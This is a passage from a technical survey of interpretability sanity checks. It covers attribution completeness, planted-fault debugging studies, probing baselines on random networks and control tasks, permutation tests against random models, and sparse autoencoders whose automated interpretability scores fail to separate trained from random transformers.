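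Two models with one input each, $f(x) = x$ and $g(x) = 3x - 2x^2$, show the conflict. With a baseline of 0 and an input of 1, both models output 0 at the baseline and 1 at the input, so any complete method must give the input a score of 1 in both cases. But the slope at the input is 1 for $f$ and −1 for $g$, so a slight increase in $x$ raises the output of $f$ and lowers the output of $g$. Someone who has only the score, and thinks both models equally likely, can predict the direction of the change no better than chance.

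With several inputs, completeness fixes only the sum of the scores, so the argument also needs linearity. For a model that adds up separate functions of each input, Integrated Gradients scores each input by how much its own function changes from the baseline, and the same problem arises for each input.

The example requires a model whose slope can change between the baseline and the input. In a linear model the slope is the same everywhere, and the score reveals it. The conflict also disappears if a method does not have to satisfy completeness. The plain gradient distinguishes $f$ from $g$, though it doesn't show how the output would respond to a large change in the input. A user can find that out by changing the input and running the model again. The theorems rule out a single list of scores that can be trusted for every purpose.

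This calls into question the medical consensus's preference, reported by Sarpong and Commey, for complete methods such as Integrated Gradients and SHAP. SHAP divides the model's output among the features using a rule from game theory. Complete methods account for the whole difference between the model's output for a patient and its output for a baseline patient, but a doctor may want to know how the output would change if one measurement were slightly higher.

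Explanation methods often disagree. Krishna and colleagues compared six methods on four tasks and found a median rank correlation below 0.5 between explanations of the same prediction. Sarpong and Commey cite this work and also infer from the theorems that disagreement is unavoidable, but that doesn't follow, since two methods could agree and both be misleading.

### Finding a fault nobody has pointed out

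Debugging was one of the main uses people had hoped for from saliency maps, but a randomization test covers only an extreme fault, a network that has learned nothing. Real faults are subtler, and Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues studied faults closer to them in *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* (2020). They showed 54 participants photographs of dogs, four breeds at a time, with a model's predictions and saliency maps, and asked them to assess the model. Each model distinguished ten breeds, and the participants saw models in five conditions.

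The team used the randomization tests to select the gradient, SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients for this study. This was sensible because a suitable method must pass the tests. They also take little compute, so they can rule out unsuitable methods before an expensive experiment. The experiment can show whether people notice from a map that something is wrong, which similarity scores don't measure. However, participants also saw the predicted breeds, so they could spot a bad model from its wrong answers and ignore the map.

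Planting a fault makes such studies possible because researchers then know what a correct explanation should show. Sarpong and Commey describe a version for text, by Bastings and colleagues, in which researchers insert a shortcut word into the training data, confirm that the model has learned to use it, and check whether the attribution method ranks it near the top. But whoever runs this check knows which word to look for, just as the researchers in the husky experiment knew to look for snow.

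In practice, users don't know in advance which spurious feature a model relies on. To study this situation, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, trained models that verifiably relied on a planted artifact and evaluated explanations as if the user didn't know about it. They tested attribution methods, methods that measure a model's sensitivity to a human concept, and methods that rank the training examples behind a prediction. None was effective in this setting, least of all for artifacts that are hard to see, such as a blurred background. A saliency map can highlight the background but can't indicate that the blur is what matters.

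The team also found that attribution methods sometimes falsely indicated that a model depended on an artifact. A randomization test would miss this error, because a map can change completely when the weights are randomized even if the original map highlighted something the trained network ignores. Someone checking a model could then spend weeks trying to remove a fault that doesn't exist.

*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) challenges these negative results. It proposes a measure that applies to all types of explanation and also assumes that the user doesn't know about the artifact. It claims that some such explanations "may be effective", in a subtitle that closely echoes the earlier study's wording. But even if an explanation contains enough information to reveal an unknown fault, a person still has to notice it.

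Few studies have tested how useful explanations are outside artificial settings. *Towards Benchmarking the Utility of Explanations for Model Debugging* (2021) warns that results from existing evaluations might not hold in real debugging, and calls for a shared collection of misleading datasets and faulty models. In 2026, Sarpong and Commey still described evaluations with domain experts on real tasks as rare. Such studies are expensive, and they often have too few participants to detect anything but a large effect.

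## Probes that succeed on random networks

Unlike a saliency map, a probe comes with a score. To test whether a language network represents parts of speech, for example, a researcher can count how often the probe identifies them correctly. But a high score may not reflect anything the network learned. The input may already have contained the answer, or the probe may have learned the task during its own training. Language researchers noticed this problem around the time of the saliency experiments and also used random networks to test for it.

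### Where a probe's accuracy comes from

To train a probe, a researcher runs sentences through a network with fixed weights and records each word's activations $h$ and its label from an annotated text. The simplest probe is linear: it computes the label scores $Ah + b$ and picks the label with the highest score. Training adjusts only $A$ and $b$. The researcher then measures accuracy on new sentences. Some researchers prefer a small multi-layer perceptron (MLP) because a network may store a property in a form that a linear probe cannot extract.

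Testing on new sentences doesn't stop a probe from memorizing words, since most of the words also appear in the training sentences. *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025) gives the example of a probe that learns to answer "verb" whenever it is given the vector for "walk". The vector doesn't need to contain any grammar. A linear rule in $d$ dimensions can split $d + 1$ points into two groups in any way, unless the points all lie in one hyperplane. The smaller BERT model's activations have 768 dimensions, so a linear probe could learn arbitrary yes-or-no labels for 769 words from random vectors alone.

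A random network's activations differ between words, as they do between photographs, so a probe can use them to predict a label when the words are good evidence for it.

### Encoders without training

*What you can cram into a single \$&!#\* vector* (Conneau, Kruszewski and colleagues, 2018) introduced ten probing tasks for encoders, networks that turn a sentence into a single vector. One task is to identify the tense of the main verb, and another is to identify which of 1,000 words the sentence contains. The paper also tested encoders with random weights for comparison.

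The best random encoder predicted tense correctly for 89.2 percent of sentences, where guessing gives 50 percent. The same encoder trained to translate English into French scored 89.5 percent. The random encoder was far better at identifying which word a sentence contained, scoring 88.8 percent against the trained encoder's 58.3. Training did help with sentence structure, raising accuracy at classifying sentences by their top-level phrases from 71.8 to 81.9 percent.

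The probe could predict the main verb's tense from a random encoder because other verbs usually indicate it. In 95.2 percent of the test sentences, the main verb's tense is also the most common tense in the sentence. Averaging the word vectors without an encoder gave 89.1 percent accuracy. However, only the encoder was random, because the word vectors had already been trained on large amounts of text.

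The results on another task were harder to explain. The probe had to detect whether someone had replaced a noun or verb with an unsuitable one, such as "a spoonful" in place of "a ploy". Averaged word vectors scored 54.2 percent, the random encoder 73.3 percent and the translation encoder 73.2 percent. Conneau and colleagues suspected a bias in the architecture but could not identify it. The probe on the random encoder classified 83 percent of the sentences as altered, including ordinary ones.

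Zhang and Bowman (2018), in *Language Modeling Teaches You More Syntax than Translation Does*, randomized the word vectors too. They used LSTMs, networks that read a sentence one word at a time. They trained MLP probes to predict each word's part of speech and varied how many tagged sentences the probes trained on. The table gives accuracy in percent for the first layer of a random LSTM and of their language model trained on the most text.

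| Tagged sentences used | 100% | 10% | 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random LSTM | 93.7 | 90.5 | 74.5 |
| Trained language model | 96.7 | 96.0 | 94.8 |
| Each word's most frequent tag | 89.9 | 88.6 | 81.8 |

When the probe is given all the data, training the network seems to add only three points. With one percent of the data, it adds 20, and the probe on the random network does worse than a simple lookup table. Zhang and Bowman suspected that this probe was recognizing neighbouring words and memorizing which tags went with which combinations, which takes many examples. To check, they trained probes to name a word from the activations at a nearby position. Probes on random LSTMs did better at this than probes on any trained LSTM. The trained networks therefore supported better tagging despite preserving less about the words, which is good evidence that they had learned some grammar.

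A random baseline can make a trained network look worse than it is. Probes on two networks may reach similar accuracy in different ways, and the difference may appear only when the probes have little training data.

### Random tags for real words

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, kept the trained network and randomized the labels. They assigned each word in the vocabulary one of 45 part-of-speech tags at random, in proportion to how often each tag occurs. If "cat" was assigned the conjunction tag, it had that tag in every sentence. They then trained a probe on these tags. A network trained on ordinary text cannot have learned them, so the probe has to memorize them word by word.

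They called this a control task and defined

$$\text{selectivity} = \text{accuracy on the real task} - \text{accuracy on the control task}$$

The table gives results in percent for probes on the first layer of ELMo, a language model from 2018.

| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| MLP, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| MLP, 10 hidden units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

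The large MLP probe has the highest accuracy, 97.3 percent, by a tenth of a point. It also learns random tags almost as well as real ones, so its accuracy is weak evidence about ELMo. Shrinking its hidden layer to ten units barely reduced accuracy and made memorizing harder. Dropout, then the most popular way to constrain probes, did not reliably help.

Hewitt and Liang also compared ELMo with an untrained network that received ELMo's word vectors. A linear probe for parts of speech reached 96.3 percent accuracy on the untrained network and 96.6 percent on ELMo's second layer. The probe's selectivity differed more, at 20.6 on the untrained network and 31.4 on the second layer. They concluded that a probe on the second layer can't rely on word identity as much and must be using something the network learned. Accuracy alone would suggest that the layer had learned almost nothing about parts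 of speech.

This inference is plausible but indirect. Almost all of the difference in selectivity comes from the control task, where accuracy was 65.2 percent on the second layer and 75.7 percent on the untrained network. The probe could still recognize many words from the second layer, and it may have used their identities to predict the real tags too.

*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects to the control task itself. In English, "love" can be a noun or a verb, but a control task always gives it the same tag. The best model for such a task only memorizes each word's tag, so a low control score may only show that the probe is bad at an unnatural problem.

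*Probing via Prompting* (2022) tests a method that reads properties out of a language model through a prompt instead of a separate classifier. The method got 74.48 percent of the random tags right, 19.80 points below its score on the real ones. That gap made it the least selective probe in the comparison, which contradicted the paper's other experiments. The paper questions the assumption that only the probe can contribute to success on random tags. The probe has to recognize each word before it can recall the tag, and the network supplies the information it needs to do so.

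*Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020), by Voita and Titov, replaces accuracy with the number of bits needed to transmit the labels to someone who already has the activations. The count includes the bits needed to describe the probe, so a long list of exceptions takes more bits than a rule that applies to many words. On Hewitt and Liang's tasks, this measure did not require tuning the probe's size first.

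Researchers still use control tasks, adapted to the shortcut they are worried about. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trains probes on activations from a model's written reasoning to predict whether patching an activation into another run will succeed. Patching works more often with activations from early in the reasoning, so a probe could score well by detecting position alone. One control therefore gives all activations at the same position the same random label, and another shuffles the real labels within each position. All 50 probes in the main analysis did better than this second control, so they detected more than position.

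### Encoded but not used

Suppose a layer has two activations, $h_1$ and $h_2$, and the network's output is $3h_1$. If $h_2$ is 1 for past-tense sentences and 0 for all others, a probe on this layer can identify past-tense sentences perfectly. But changing $h_2$ has no effect on the output, so the network encodes tense without using it.

Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy showed in *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020) that this also happens in trained networks. They compared models trained on data where a property was useful for the task with models trained on data where it wasn't. The properties included verb tense and whether the subject and object were singular or plural. Probes recovered them about equally well from both kinds of model, even when the models had learned their word vectors from scratch.

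A random baseline cannot show whether a trained network uses the property a probe detects. If the probe does better on the trained network than on a thousand random ones, training has made the property easier to read, perhaps as a by-product of learning something else. To test whether the network uses the property, researchers have to intervene, for example with amnesic probing, which removes the property from the activations and checks whether the network's predictions change.

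### Borrowed or found independently

The probing baselines did not come from the saliency paper. Conneau and colleagues published theirs in May 2018 and credited the untrained encoder to their own 2017 work on sentence encoders. Zhang and Bowman followed in September 2018, a month before the preprint of "Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps". A workshop version of the saliency result also dates from 2018, but the 2017 baseline is older than that too. Zhang and Bowman don't cite the saliency work. They cite the 2018 probing study and a tradition called reservoir computing, in which engineers train only a readout on top of a fixed random network.

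Judging by the references, there was no influence in the other direction either. Adebayo and colleagues cite none of these language baselines, though they cite Alain and Bengio's 2016 paper on probes in image networks, which had already tried probes on a random network.

Both groups cite the 2017 paper in which Zhang, Bengio and others trained networks on random labels. Adebayo and colleagues write that it inspired their label test, and Moritz Hardt co-wrote both that paper and the saliency paper. Hewitt and Liang cite it for their control tasks but do not cite the saliency paper, although it had been out for almost a year. Shuffling labels picture by picture leaves no pattern to learn, while a control task gives every occurrence of a word the same label. Hewitt and Liang also retrained only the probe, whereas Adebayo and colleagues retrained the entire network.

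On this evidence, the language researchers developed their tests independently. They may have heard of the saliency experiments in conversation, but they did not need them to think of the idea, because anyone who trains a classifier on a network's activations has an obvious reason to ask how well it would do if the network were untrained.

### A test against a hundred random networks

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) uses the term "dead salmon" for an explanation that a full analysis produces when run on a null model. It cites the saliency paper as an example of this problem and traces its own proposed test to the early work on probing.

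Its opening example is a BERT model with random weights that processes 300 texts from IMDb film reviews. The analysis averages each text's activations over all words and reduces them to a few main directions of variation per layer. Several of these directions correlate with whether the review is positive, at the usual threshold of $p < 0.05$. About one in 20 directions would pass this threshold by chance, and the analysis deliberately omits the correction for multiple comparisons that made the salmon's brain activity disappear. A simple probe on the same activations also predicts sentiment better than chance.

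The correction would remove the correlations, but not the success of a probe that picks up words such as "awful", which really do predict a bad review. For such cases, the paper proposes a test with the following steps. The researcher computes a score $T_{\text{obs}}$ for the trained network, such as the probe's accuracy. The researcher then makes $B$ random versions of the network, trains a new probe on each and records the scores $T^{(b)}_{\text{null}}$. The p-value is

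$$\hat p = \frac{1 + \sum_{b=1}^{B} \mathbf{1}\{T^{(b)}_{\text{null}} \ge T_{\text{obs}}\}}{B + 1}$$

where the sum counts the random networks that score at least as high as the trained one.

Suppose a probe on a trained network is right 84 percent of the time. Of 20 random networks, one scores 85 percent, one scores 84 and the other 18 score lower. Two networks match or beat the trained one, so $\hat p = (1 + 2)/(20 + 1) = 0.14$. The result isn't significant, even though 84 percent is far above the 50 percent expected from guessing. If no random network had reached 84 percent, the p-value would have been $1/21$, or 0.048.

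The added 1 counts the trained network as one of the candidates. If training had made no difference, each of the 21 networks would be equally likely to come first, so the trained one would have a 1 in 21 chance of doing so. Without the added 1, a researcher whose trained network beat a single random network, the only one tried, would report a p-value of zero.

### What remains of the probing results

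The paper applies the test to three probing tasks, with 100 random networks for each. In the first, linear probes predict the sentiment of 1,000 texts. Probes on every layer of the trained BERT do much better than guessing, but none can be distinguished from probes on the random networks. BERT's advantage over the random networks grows in the later layers, and a larger sample might have revealed a difference, so the result is only weak evidence that BERT has learned nothing about sentiment.

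In the second task, probes predict parts of speech in 500 sentences. Only probes on the middle layers do significantly better than probes on the random networks, and this margin is much smaller than their margin over a baseline that always gives the most common answer. The other layers also contain information about parts of speech, but much of it was already available from the words, and random layers preserve it. Zhang and Bowman had found the same with LSTMs.

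The third task comes from research on whether language models contain a map of the world. Probes predict a place's latitude and longitude from the activations its name produces in Pythia-160M, a small language model. The random versions of the model keep the learned word vectors and randomize only the layers above them. The word vectors alone explain about 45 percent of the variation in the coordinates ($R^2 \approx 0.45$). Random layers reduce this to about 38 percent by the last layer, while the trained layers improve it slightly. In the final layers, the trained model scores about 25 standard deviations above the random ones.

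That number is easy to misread because it measures the gain against the spread among random networks. That spread is small, so even a slight gain can be many standard deviations. The 45 percent reflects some real geographic information in the word vectors, which the model learned in training. The comparison shows only that the layers above them add a little more.

The paper claims that no "dead salmons", or false positives, can remain when the test uses fully random networks. This is too strong, because a test at the 5 percent level still gives a false positive up to 5 percent of the time. Testing every layer also brings back the problem in the original dead salmon study, where many uncorrected comparisons produced false positives. BERT-base has 12 layers, so a Bonferroni correction lowers the threshold to $0.05/12 = 1/240$. With 100 random networks, the smallest possible p-value is $1/101$,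 so no layer can pass. Passing would require at least 239 random networks.

### Four ways to go wrong, and more than one null model

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* distinguishes four kinds of failure that researchers tend to group together as fragility. All four can occur with probes.

Estimation error is variation due to limited data, random seeds or uncorrected tests. With 300 reviews, the accuracy of guessing has a standard error of nearly three percentage points. Misspecification means that even the best explanation of the permitted kind fits badly. If a property holds exactly when one of two activations is on and the other is off, no linear probe can classify all four combinations correctly, though the network may represent the property well.

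Non-identifiability means that several incompatible explanations fit the data equally well. If two activations are always equal in the test data, a probe that reads the first is as accurate as one that reads the second, so the data can't show which activation matters. Circuit analyses have a similar problem. The last failure is claiming something other than what was measured, as when a researcher finds that a probe can read a concept from the activations and reports that the network computes it.

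The random BERT example combines estimation error with such a mismatch. Ordinary statistics can deal with the estimation error, and null models can deal with much of the mismatch. Neither resolves non-identifiability, which the paper describes as the deepest of the four problems.

A fully random network isn't the only possible null model, and different ones answer different questions.

| Null model | What it keeps | What a difference from it suggests |
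|---|---|---|
| All weights random | The architecture | Training contributed something |
| Layers random, word vectors learned | The learned word vectors | The layers add to the word vectors |
| One block of layers random | All other trained layers | That block matters |
| Checkpoint from early in training | Whatever the network had learned by then | Later training contributed |
| Activations rotated at random | Distances and angles between activations | The result depends on particular units |

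The choice of null model has to fit the method. A rotation $Q$ is useless for testing an ordinary linear probe, since

$$(Qw) \cdot (Qh) = w \cdot h$$

and a probe with weights $Qw$ does exactly as well on the rotated activations as the old one did on the originals. It is better suited to a claim that a single unit stands for a concept, because a rotation mixes the units together. It also costs very little, since it can reuse activations that are already stored.

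The paper calls passing such a test "a low bar". It recommends that researchers state in advance which questions an explanation should answer, report how far even the best explanation falls short, and, if several explanations fit, report the full range. For a probe, this could mean reporting the gain over random networks with its uncertainty, then intervening on the network to test whether it uses the information the probe can read.

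## Sparse autoencoders trained on random transformers

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) splits a network's activations into thousands of directions, and a language model then describes each one. Unlike with a probe, the researcher doesn't have to choose in advance which property to look for. Because the correct directions aren't known, researchers judge an SAE by how well it reconstructs the activations and how well the descriptions fit. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) found that on both measures, SAEs for transformers with random weights scored close to those for trained transformers.

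### Superposition and the SAE

In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) describe one unit in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. They suspect the cause is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has units by giving each feature its own direction across many units.

Two units can hold three features this way, with directions spaced 120 degrees apart:

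$$d_1 = (1,\ 0), \qquad d_2 = (-0.5,\ 0.87), \qquad d_3 = (-0.5,\ -0.87)$$

The activation $(2, 0)$ is then $2d_1$. The three directions add up to zero, so the activation also equals $3d_1 + d_2 + d_3$ and infinitely many other combinations of them. An SAE is trained to find a combination with few active features.

It has two parts. The encoder turns an activation vector $x$ into a list of strengths, one for each entry in its dictionary, and the decoder adds up the dictionary's directions in those proportions:

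$$f_i(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(W_e(x - b_d) + b_e\big)_i, \qquad \hat{x} = b_d + \sum_i f_i(x)\, d_i$$

Each entry, with its direction and the inputs that activate it, is a latent. Training adjusts the encoder weights $W_e$, the directions $d_i$ and the constants $b_d$ and $b_e$ to reduce

$$\|x - \hat{x}\|^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i(x)$$

The first term penalizes poor reconstruction and the second penalizes activity. In the example, $2d_1$ and $3d_1 + d_2 + d_3$ both reconstruct the activation perfectly, but the activity penalty is $2\lambda$ for $2d_1$ and $5\lambda$ for the other.

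An encoder that uses the three directions as its weights, with no constants, gives the sparser solution. For $(2, 0)$ its sums are 2, −1 and −1, and the ReLU leaves 2, 0 and 0. If features 1 and 2 are both active at strength 1, however, their directions interfere and the encoder returns only 0.5 for each, which is why superposition works well only when few features are active at once.

Bricken and colleagues trained SAEs on 8 billion activation vectors from a one-layer transformer, and mostly studied a dictionary of 4,096 latents for 512 units. Heap and colleagues used a variant called TopK, which has no penalty. It keeps the $k$ largest strengths, here 32, and sets the others to zero. Their dictionaries had 64 latents for every number in the activation vector, or 262,144 latents for the largest model, which has 4,096 numbers per vector.

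An SAE's training loss doesn't depend on how the network produces or uses the activations. An SAE will therefore train on any collection of vectors, including activations from an untrained network.

### How a language model scores a latent

There are too many latents (262,144) to describe by hand, so researchers collect the texts on which a latent is most active, mark the tokens that activate it, and ask a language model what they have in common. Heap and colleagues used a 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1. A description might be "the color black" or "polite expressions of gratitude".

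The same model then tests the description. In *fuzzing*, the model is given passages with some tokens marked and uses the description to judge whether the latent is active on the marked tokens. In *detection*, nothing is marked, and the model judges whether the latent is active anywhere in the passage. Both tests take less compute than an earlier method in which a language model predicts how strongly the latent activates on every token and the researcher correlates the predictions with the real values.

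Heap and colleagues summarized the answers by AUROC, the probability that the model rates a randomly chosen positive example higher than a randomly chosen negative one. Suppose the model rates two correctly marked passages 0.9 and 0.6, and two wrongly marked ones 0.7 and 0.2. The correct passage has the higher rating in three of the four pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75, compared with 0.5 for guessing.

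A high score means that the description predicts where the latent is active. The network may still not use the latent's direction, just as it may not use a property that a probe can read.

### Five versions of each model

The experiments used Pythia, a family of language models whose developers published the weights from every stage of training, including the initial random ones. Heap and colleagues took five of these models, ranging from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and made five variants of each.

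| Variant | Layers | Embeddings (one vector per token) |
|---|---|---|
| Trained | Trained | Trained |
| Re-randomized, excluding embeddings | Random | Trained |
| Re-randomized, including embeddings | Random | Random |
| Step 0 | As before training | As before training |
| Noise control | Trained | A new random vector each time a token occurs |

For the two re-randomized variants, the team replaced each trained weight matrix with random weights drawn from a normal distribution with the same mean and variance. Training changes the size of the weights, so these variants are closer in scale to the trained model than the step-0 model is.

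In the other four variants, the word "papers" always enters the network as the same vector, but in the noise control it enters as a different vector at each occurrence, so no latent can learn to detect it. Heap and colleagues therefore expected descriptions of the control's latents to do no better than chance.

They trained a separate SAE on 100 million tokens of text for each layer they studied, and then scored 100 randomly chosen latents from each SAE. In the largest model, they studied every fourth layer.

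Researchers can compare two saliency maps pixel by pixel, but they can't compare two SAEs latent by latent, because an SAE trained on a random network has its own dictionary. Its latent 500, for example, has no counterpart in the trained network's SAE. Heap and colleagues therefore compared average scores, which can be the same even if the two SAEs share no latents.

### The scores

On all five model sizes, the fuzzing curves for the trained and random variants were much closer to each other than to those for the noise control. For Pythia-6.9B, Heap and colleagues also published AUROC scores for individual latents, two chosen at random from each of eight layers. The table averages these scores.

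| Variant | Layers 0 and 4 | Layers 24 and 28 | All eight layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained | 0.94 | 0.71 | 0.85 |
| Re-randomized, excluding embeddings | 0.83 | 0.94 | 0.87 |
| Re-randomized, including embeddings | 0.81 | 0.87 | 0.87 |
| Noise control | 0.51 | 0.46 | 0.49 |

Each value in the first two columns rests on only four latents, so small differences mean little. The overall averages still differ clearly, with three variants near 0.86 and the control at chance. In the last layers, the trained model's latents score lower than the random models', so someone using this score to identify the trained network could pick the wrong one. In the full sample of 100 latents per layer, the trained 6.9B model's scores also declined in the later layers.

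The SAEs also reconstructed the activations of the random models about as well as those of the trained model, and often far better than those of the control. On some reconstruction measures, particularly in the larger models, the re-randomized variants were closer to the trained model than the step-0 variant was, probably because they kept the scale of the trained weights.

The result was stable in several checks. On Pythia-160M, the variants kept their order when the team changed the dictionary size and halved the number of active latents. Training the SAEs on a billion tokens instead of 100 million made no qualitative difference on Pythia-70M and Pythia-410M.

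The auto-interpretability score can fail to distinguish a poor SAE from a normal one, as well as an untrained network from a trained one. The team trained deliberately poor SAEs on Pythia-1B, with only two latents per activation dimension and four active at a time. These reconstructed the activations clearly worse than the normal SAEs did, but their auto-interpretability scores were similar.

### Why one common score does not apply

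Researchers also judge an SAE by how well the language model still works when the SAE's reconstruction $\hat{x}$ replaces the real activations. The usual measure is the share of the loss recovered:

$$\frac{L_{\text{zero}} - L_{\text{SAE}}}{L_{\text{zero}} - L_{\text{original}}}$$

Here $L$ is the model's error at predicting the next token, measured with its original activations, with the SAE's reconstruction of them, or with zeros in their place. If these errors are 3, 3.35 and 10, the SAE recovers 95 percent of the loss.

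A random model can't predict the next token in any of the three cases. Pythia has a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, and spreading the probability evenly over them gives a loss of $\ln 50{,}000 \approx 10.8$. If the random model's loss is 10.83 with its original activations, 10.82 with zeros and 10.85 with the reconstruction, the formula gives $(-0.03)/(-0.01) = 3$, or a meaningless 300 percent recovered. Heap and colleagues therefore treat the score as meaningful only for the trained model.

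The comparison is somewhat unfair to SAEs because the only standard measure that involves the network's behaviour is unavailable for the random models. The remaining measures involve only the activations and the text.

### One word or many

Heap and colleagues suspected that the latents themselves differed even though their scores were alike. To check, they measured how widely each latent's activity is spread over the vocabulary. If $p_t$ is the share of a latent's total activation that falls on token $t$, in the texts that activate it most, its entropy is

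$$H = -\sum_t p_t \log_2 p_t$$

A latent that is active only on "vegetables" has an entropy of 0 bits. A latent whose activation is spread evenly over eight tokens has an entropy of $-8 \times \tfrac{1}{8}\log_2\tfrac{1}{8} = 3$ bits. If half the activation falls on one token and a quarter on each of two others, the entropy is 1.5 bits.

Entropy rose from layer to layer in the trained models, stayed low in the random models, and was high throughout in the noise control. The latents listed for Pythia-6.9B follow this pattern.

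| Variant | Mean entropy, layers 0 and 4 | Mean entropy, layers 24 and 28 |
|---|---|---|
| Trained | 0.10 | 0.52 |
| Re-randomized, excluding embeddings | 0.19 | 0.06 |
| Re-randomized, including embeddings | 0.10 | 0.08 |
| Noise control | 0.57 | 0.51 |

The published entropy values are probably fractions of some maximum, because they are too low to be in bits. One control latent is active at nearly equal strength on a hyphen, "un" and "the" in its three top listed examples. Those three alone would come to 1.6 bits, yet no listed latent has an entropy above 0.74.

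One latent in layer 12 of the step-0 model is active on the word "trainers", whether the text is about tennis coaches, medical simulators or running shoes. Another, in layer 20 of a re-randomized model, is active on "Stark" in Starkville, in the name of a lighting company and in Tony Stark. Both respond to a string of letters regardless of its meaning. A latent in layer 20 of the trained model instead responds to parts of several names in articles about actresses, including Lena Dunham, Angelina Jolie and Olivia Colman. This latent has an entropy of 0.64 and an AUROC of 0.90.

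Single-token latents are among the easiest to describe, so they tend to get high scores. In the last listed layer of one random model, a latent active only on the ampersand has an AUROC of 1.0. The trained model's later latents are harder to describe, which may be why they score lower. One in layer 28 is active on part of the name Procter & Gamble, but the language model described it only as short fragments of words, and its AUROC is 0.71.

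Entropy by itself does not measure abstraction, because the noise control has the highest entropy in the early layers even though its latents follow no pattern in the text. Heap and colleagues plotted entropy against AUROC for each latent. In the random models, latents with higher entropy tended to have lower AUROC. Only the trained model had latents with both high entropy and high AUROC, which were active on many different tokens and still matched their descriptions.

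The listed latents distinguish the networks just as clearly. With an arbitrary cutoff of entropy above 0.4 and AUROC above 0.75, six of the trained model's 16 latents pass, while none of the 48 from the two re-randomized variants and the noise control do. Averaging removed the information needed to tell the networks apart.

### From "can interpret" to "do not distinguish"

Heap and colleagues changed their claims as the evidence grew. The first version, from January 2025, was titled *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers*. They wrote in the abstract that random and trained transformers produce "similarly interpretable SAE latents" across model sizes and layers. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), which tests SAEs by randomizing parts of the SAE instead of the transformer, still cites the work under its original title.

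The revised version appeared at ICLR 2026 as *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*. It limits the claim to "many settings" and to average scores. The team also added detection scores, longer SAE training, repeated runs on the smallest model, and the plot of entropy against AUROC.

The new title fits the evidence better. Guided Backpropagation failed the 2018 test because its explanations stayed the same after the upper layers were randomized. The SAE explanations do change, from latents for groups of related words to latents for single tokens, so the SAEs pass by that standard, but the average score fails.

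The narrower claim still matters in practice, because a developer who reports that most of an SAE's latents score well has not shown that those latents reflect anything the model learned.

### Where the structure comes from

Heap and colleagues offer two explanations for the high scores on random networks. Text may already have a sparse structure, which random layers preserve. Random layers may also make their inputs sparser, or even create sparse structure where there was none.

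Preserving it takes very little. Suppose sparse features $z$ produce an input $x = Dz + \varepsilon$, where the columns of $D$ are the features' directions and $\varepsilon$ is a little noise. Multiplying by any weight matrix $W$ gives

$$Wx = (WD)z + W\varepsilon$$

The same sparse $z$ now produces the output with new directions $WD$. In the two-unit example, $W = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 1 \\ 2 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$ maps the direction $(1, 0)$ to $(0, 2)$ and the activation $(2, 0)$ to $(0, 4)$, so the feature still has a strength of 2. An SAE can find the feature in its new direction whether or not $W$ was learned.

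A transformer also preserves the token's embedding more directly. Each layer adds its output to a running total, the residual stream, which starts out as that embedding. Heap and colleagues trained their SAEs on this total, so the original embedding is still part of the SAEs' input even after many random layers.

The equation doesn't cover the ReLU and other non-linear steps. The team examined these with artificial data, using a method from Sharkey, Braun and Millidge (2022), *Taking features out of superposition with sparse autoencoders*. They placed 512 features in 256 dimensions, with about five active at a time. An SAE with the right sparsity penalty recovered the feature directions almost perfectly. They then passed the data through a random two-layer network and trained new SAEs on its outputs, and did the same with Gaussian noise with the same mean and variance as the data.

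The SAEs needed far less activity to reconstruct structured inputs to a given accuracy than to reconstruct noise. This advantage nearly disappeared on the outputs, because the random network made them fairly sparse almost regardless of the input. Real word vectors also became easier to reconstruct sparsely after passing through such a network. These results support the second explanation, though the networks were small and had no attention, the part of a transformer that combines information from different tokens.

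The team left open which explanation matters more in transformers, but their noise control helps separate the two for the auto-interpretability scores. Sparse activations alone are not enough for a high score, because the description has to predict activity from the text, which requires some consistent link between tokens and vectors. When the control removed that link, the scores fell to chance. Models with random embeddings scored just as well as those with learned ones, so it is enough for each token to always have the same vector.

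On this view, the high scores are unsurprising. Each position in a text holds exactly one of about 50,000 tokens, which is as sparse as data can be, and the largest SAE has five latents for every token in the vocabulary. Latents that respond to a single token come from the text, just as an edge detector's outlines come from the photograph.

The second explanation is more plausible for the reconstruction scores, but the control results don't fit it well. If passing through layers made noise sparser, the control should have become easier to reconstruct with depth, but its reconstruction errors tended to grow. This doesn't settle the question, because the control's layers were trained rather than random.

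### Two baselines that did find a gap

Bricken and colleagues trained an SAE on a random transformer in 2023, before Heap and colleagues, as a baseline for their one-layer model. They found the SAE much less interpretable when the transformer's weights were random.

Several differences between the studies could explain the disagreement. Bricken and colleagues trained their SAEs on the units inside the layer rather than on the residual stream, so random weights and a ReLU had mixed the embedding before it reached the SAE. Their main dictionary was also too small to give every token its own latent. These differences varied together, so the two studies alone cannot show which one matters.

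In 2024, Karvonen and colleagues tested SAEs on language models that had learned chess from lists of moves. Researchers can reconstruct the board from the moves, so they know what a good latent in such a model could represent, such as a knight on a particular square. SAEs trained on random versions of the model captured these facts less well than SAEs trained on the model that had learned chess.

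This result is compatible with Heap's. A single move rarely reveals where all the pieces are, so a network has to keep track of the game to represent the board, which a random network hasn't learned to do. The word "vegetables", by contrast, can be read from the input. Probes on random encoders had shown a similar contrast between tense and sentence structure.

The chess result gives a reason to trust SAEs when a random network does badly and the researcher knows the right answer. In ordinary language models, researchers have no known answer like the state of the chessboard to check against, so they rely on automatic descriptions.

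### Other problems with the scores

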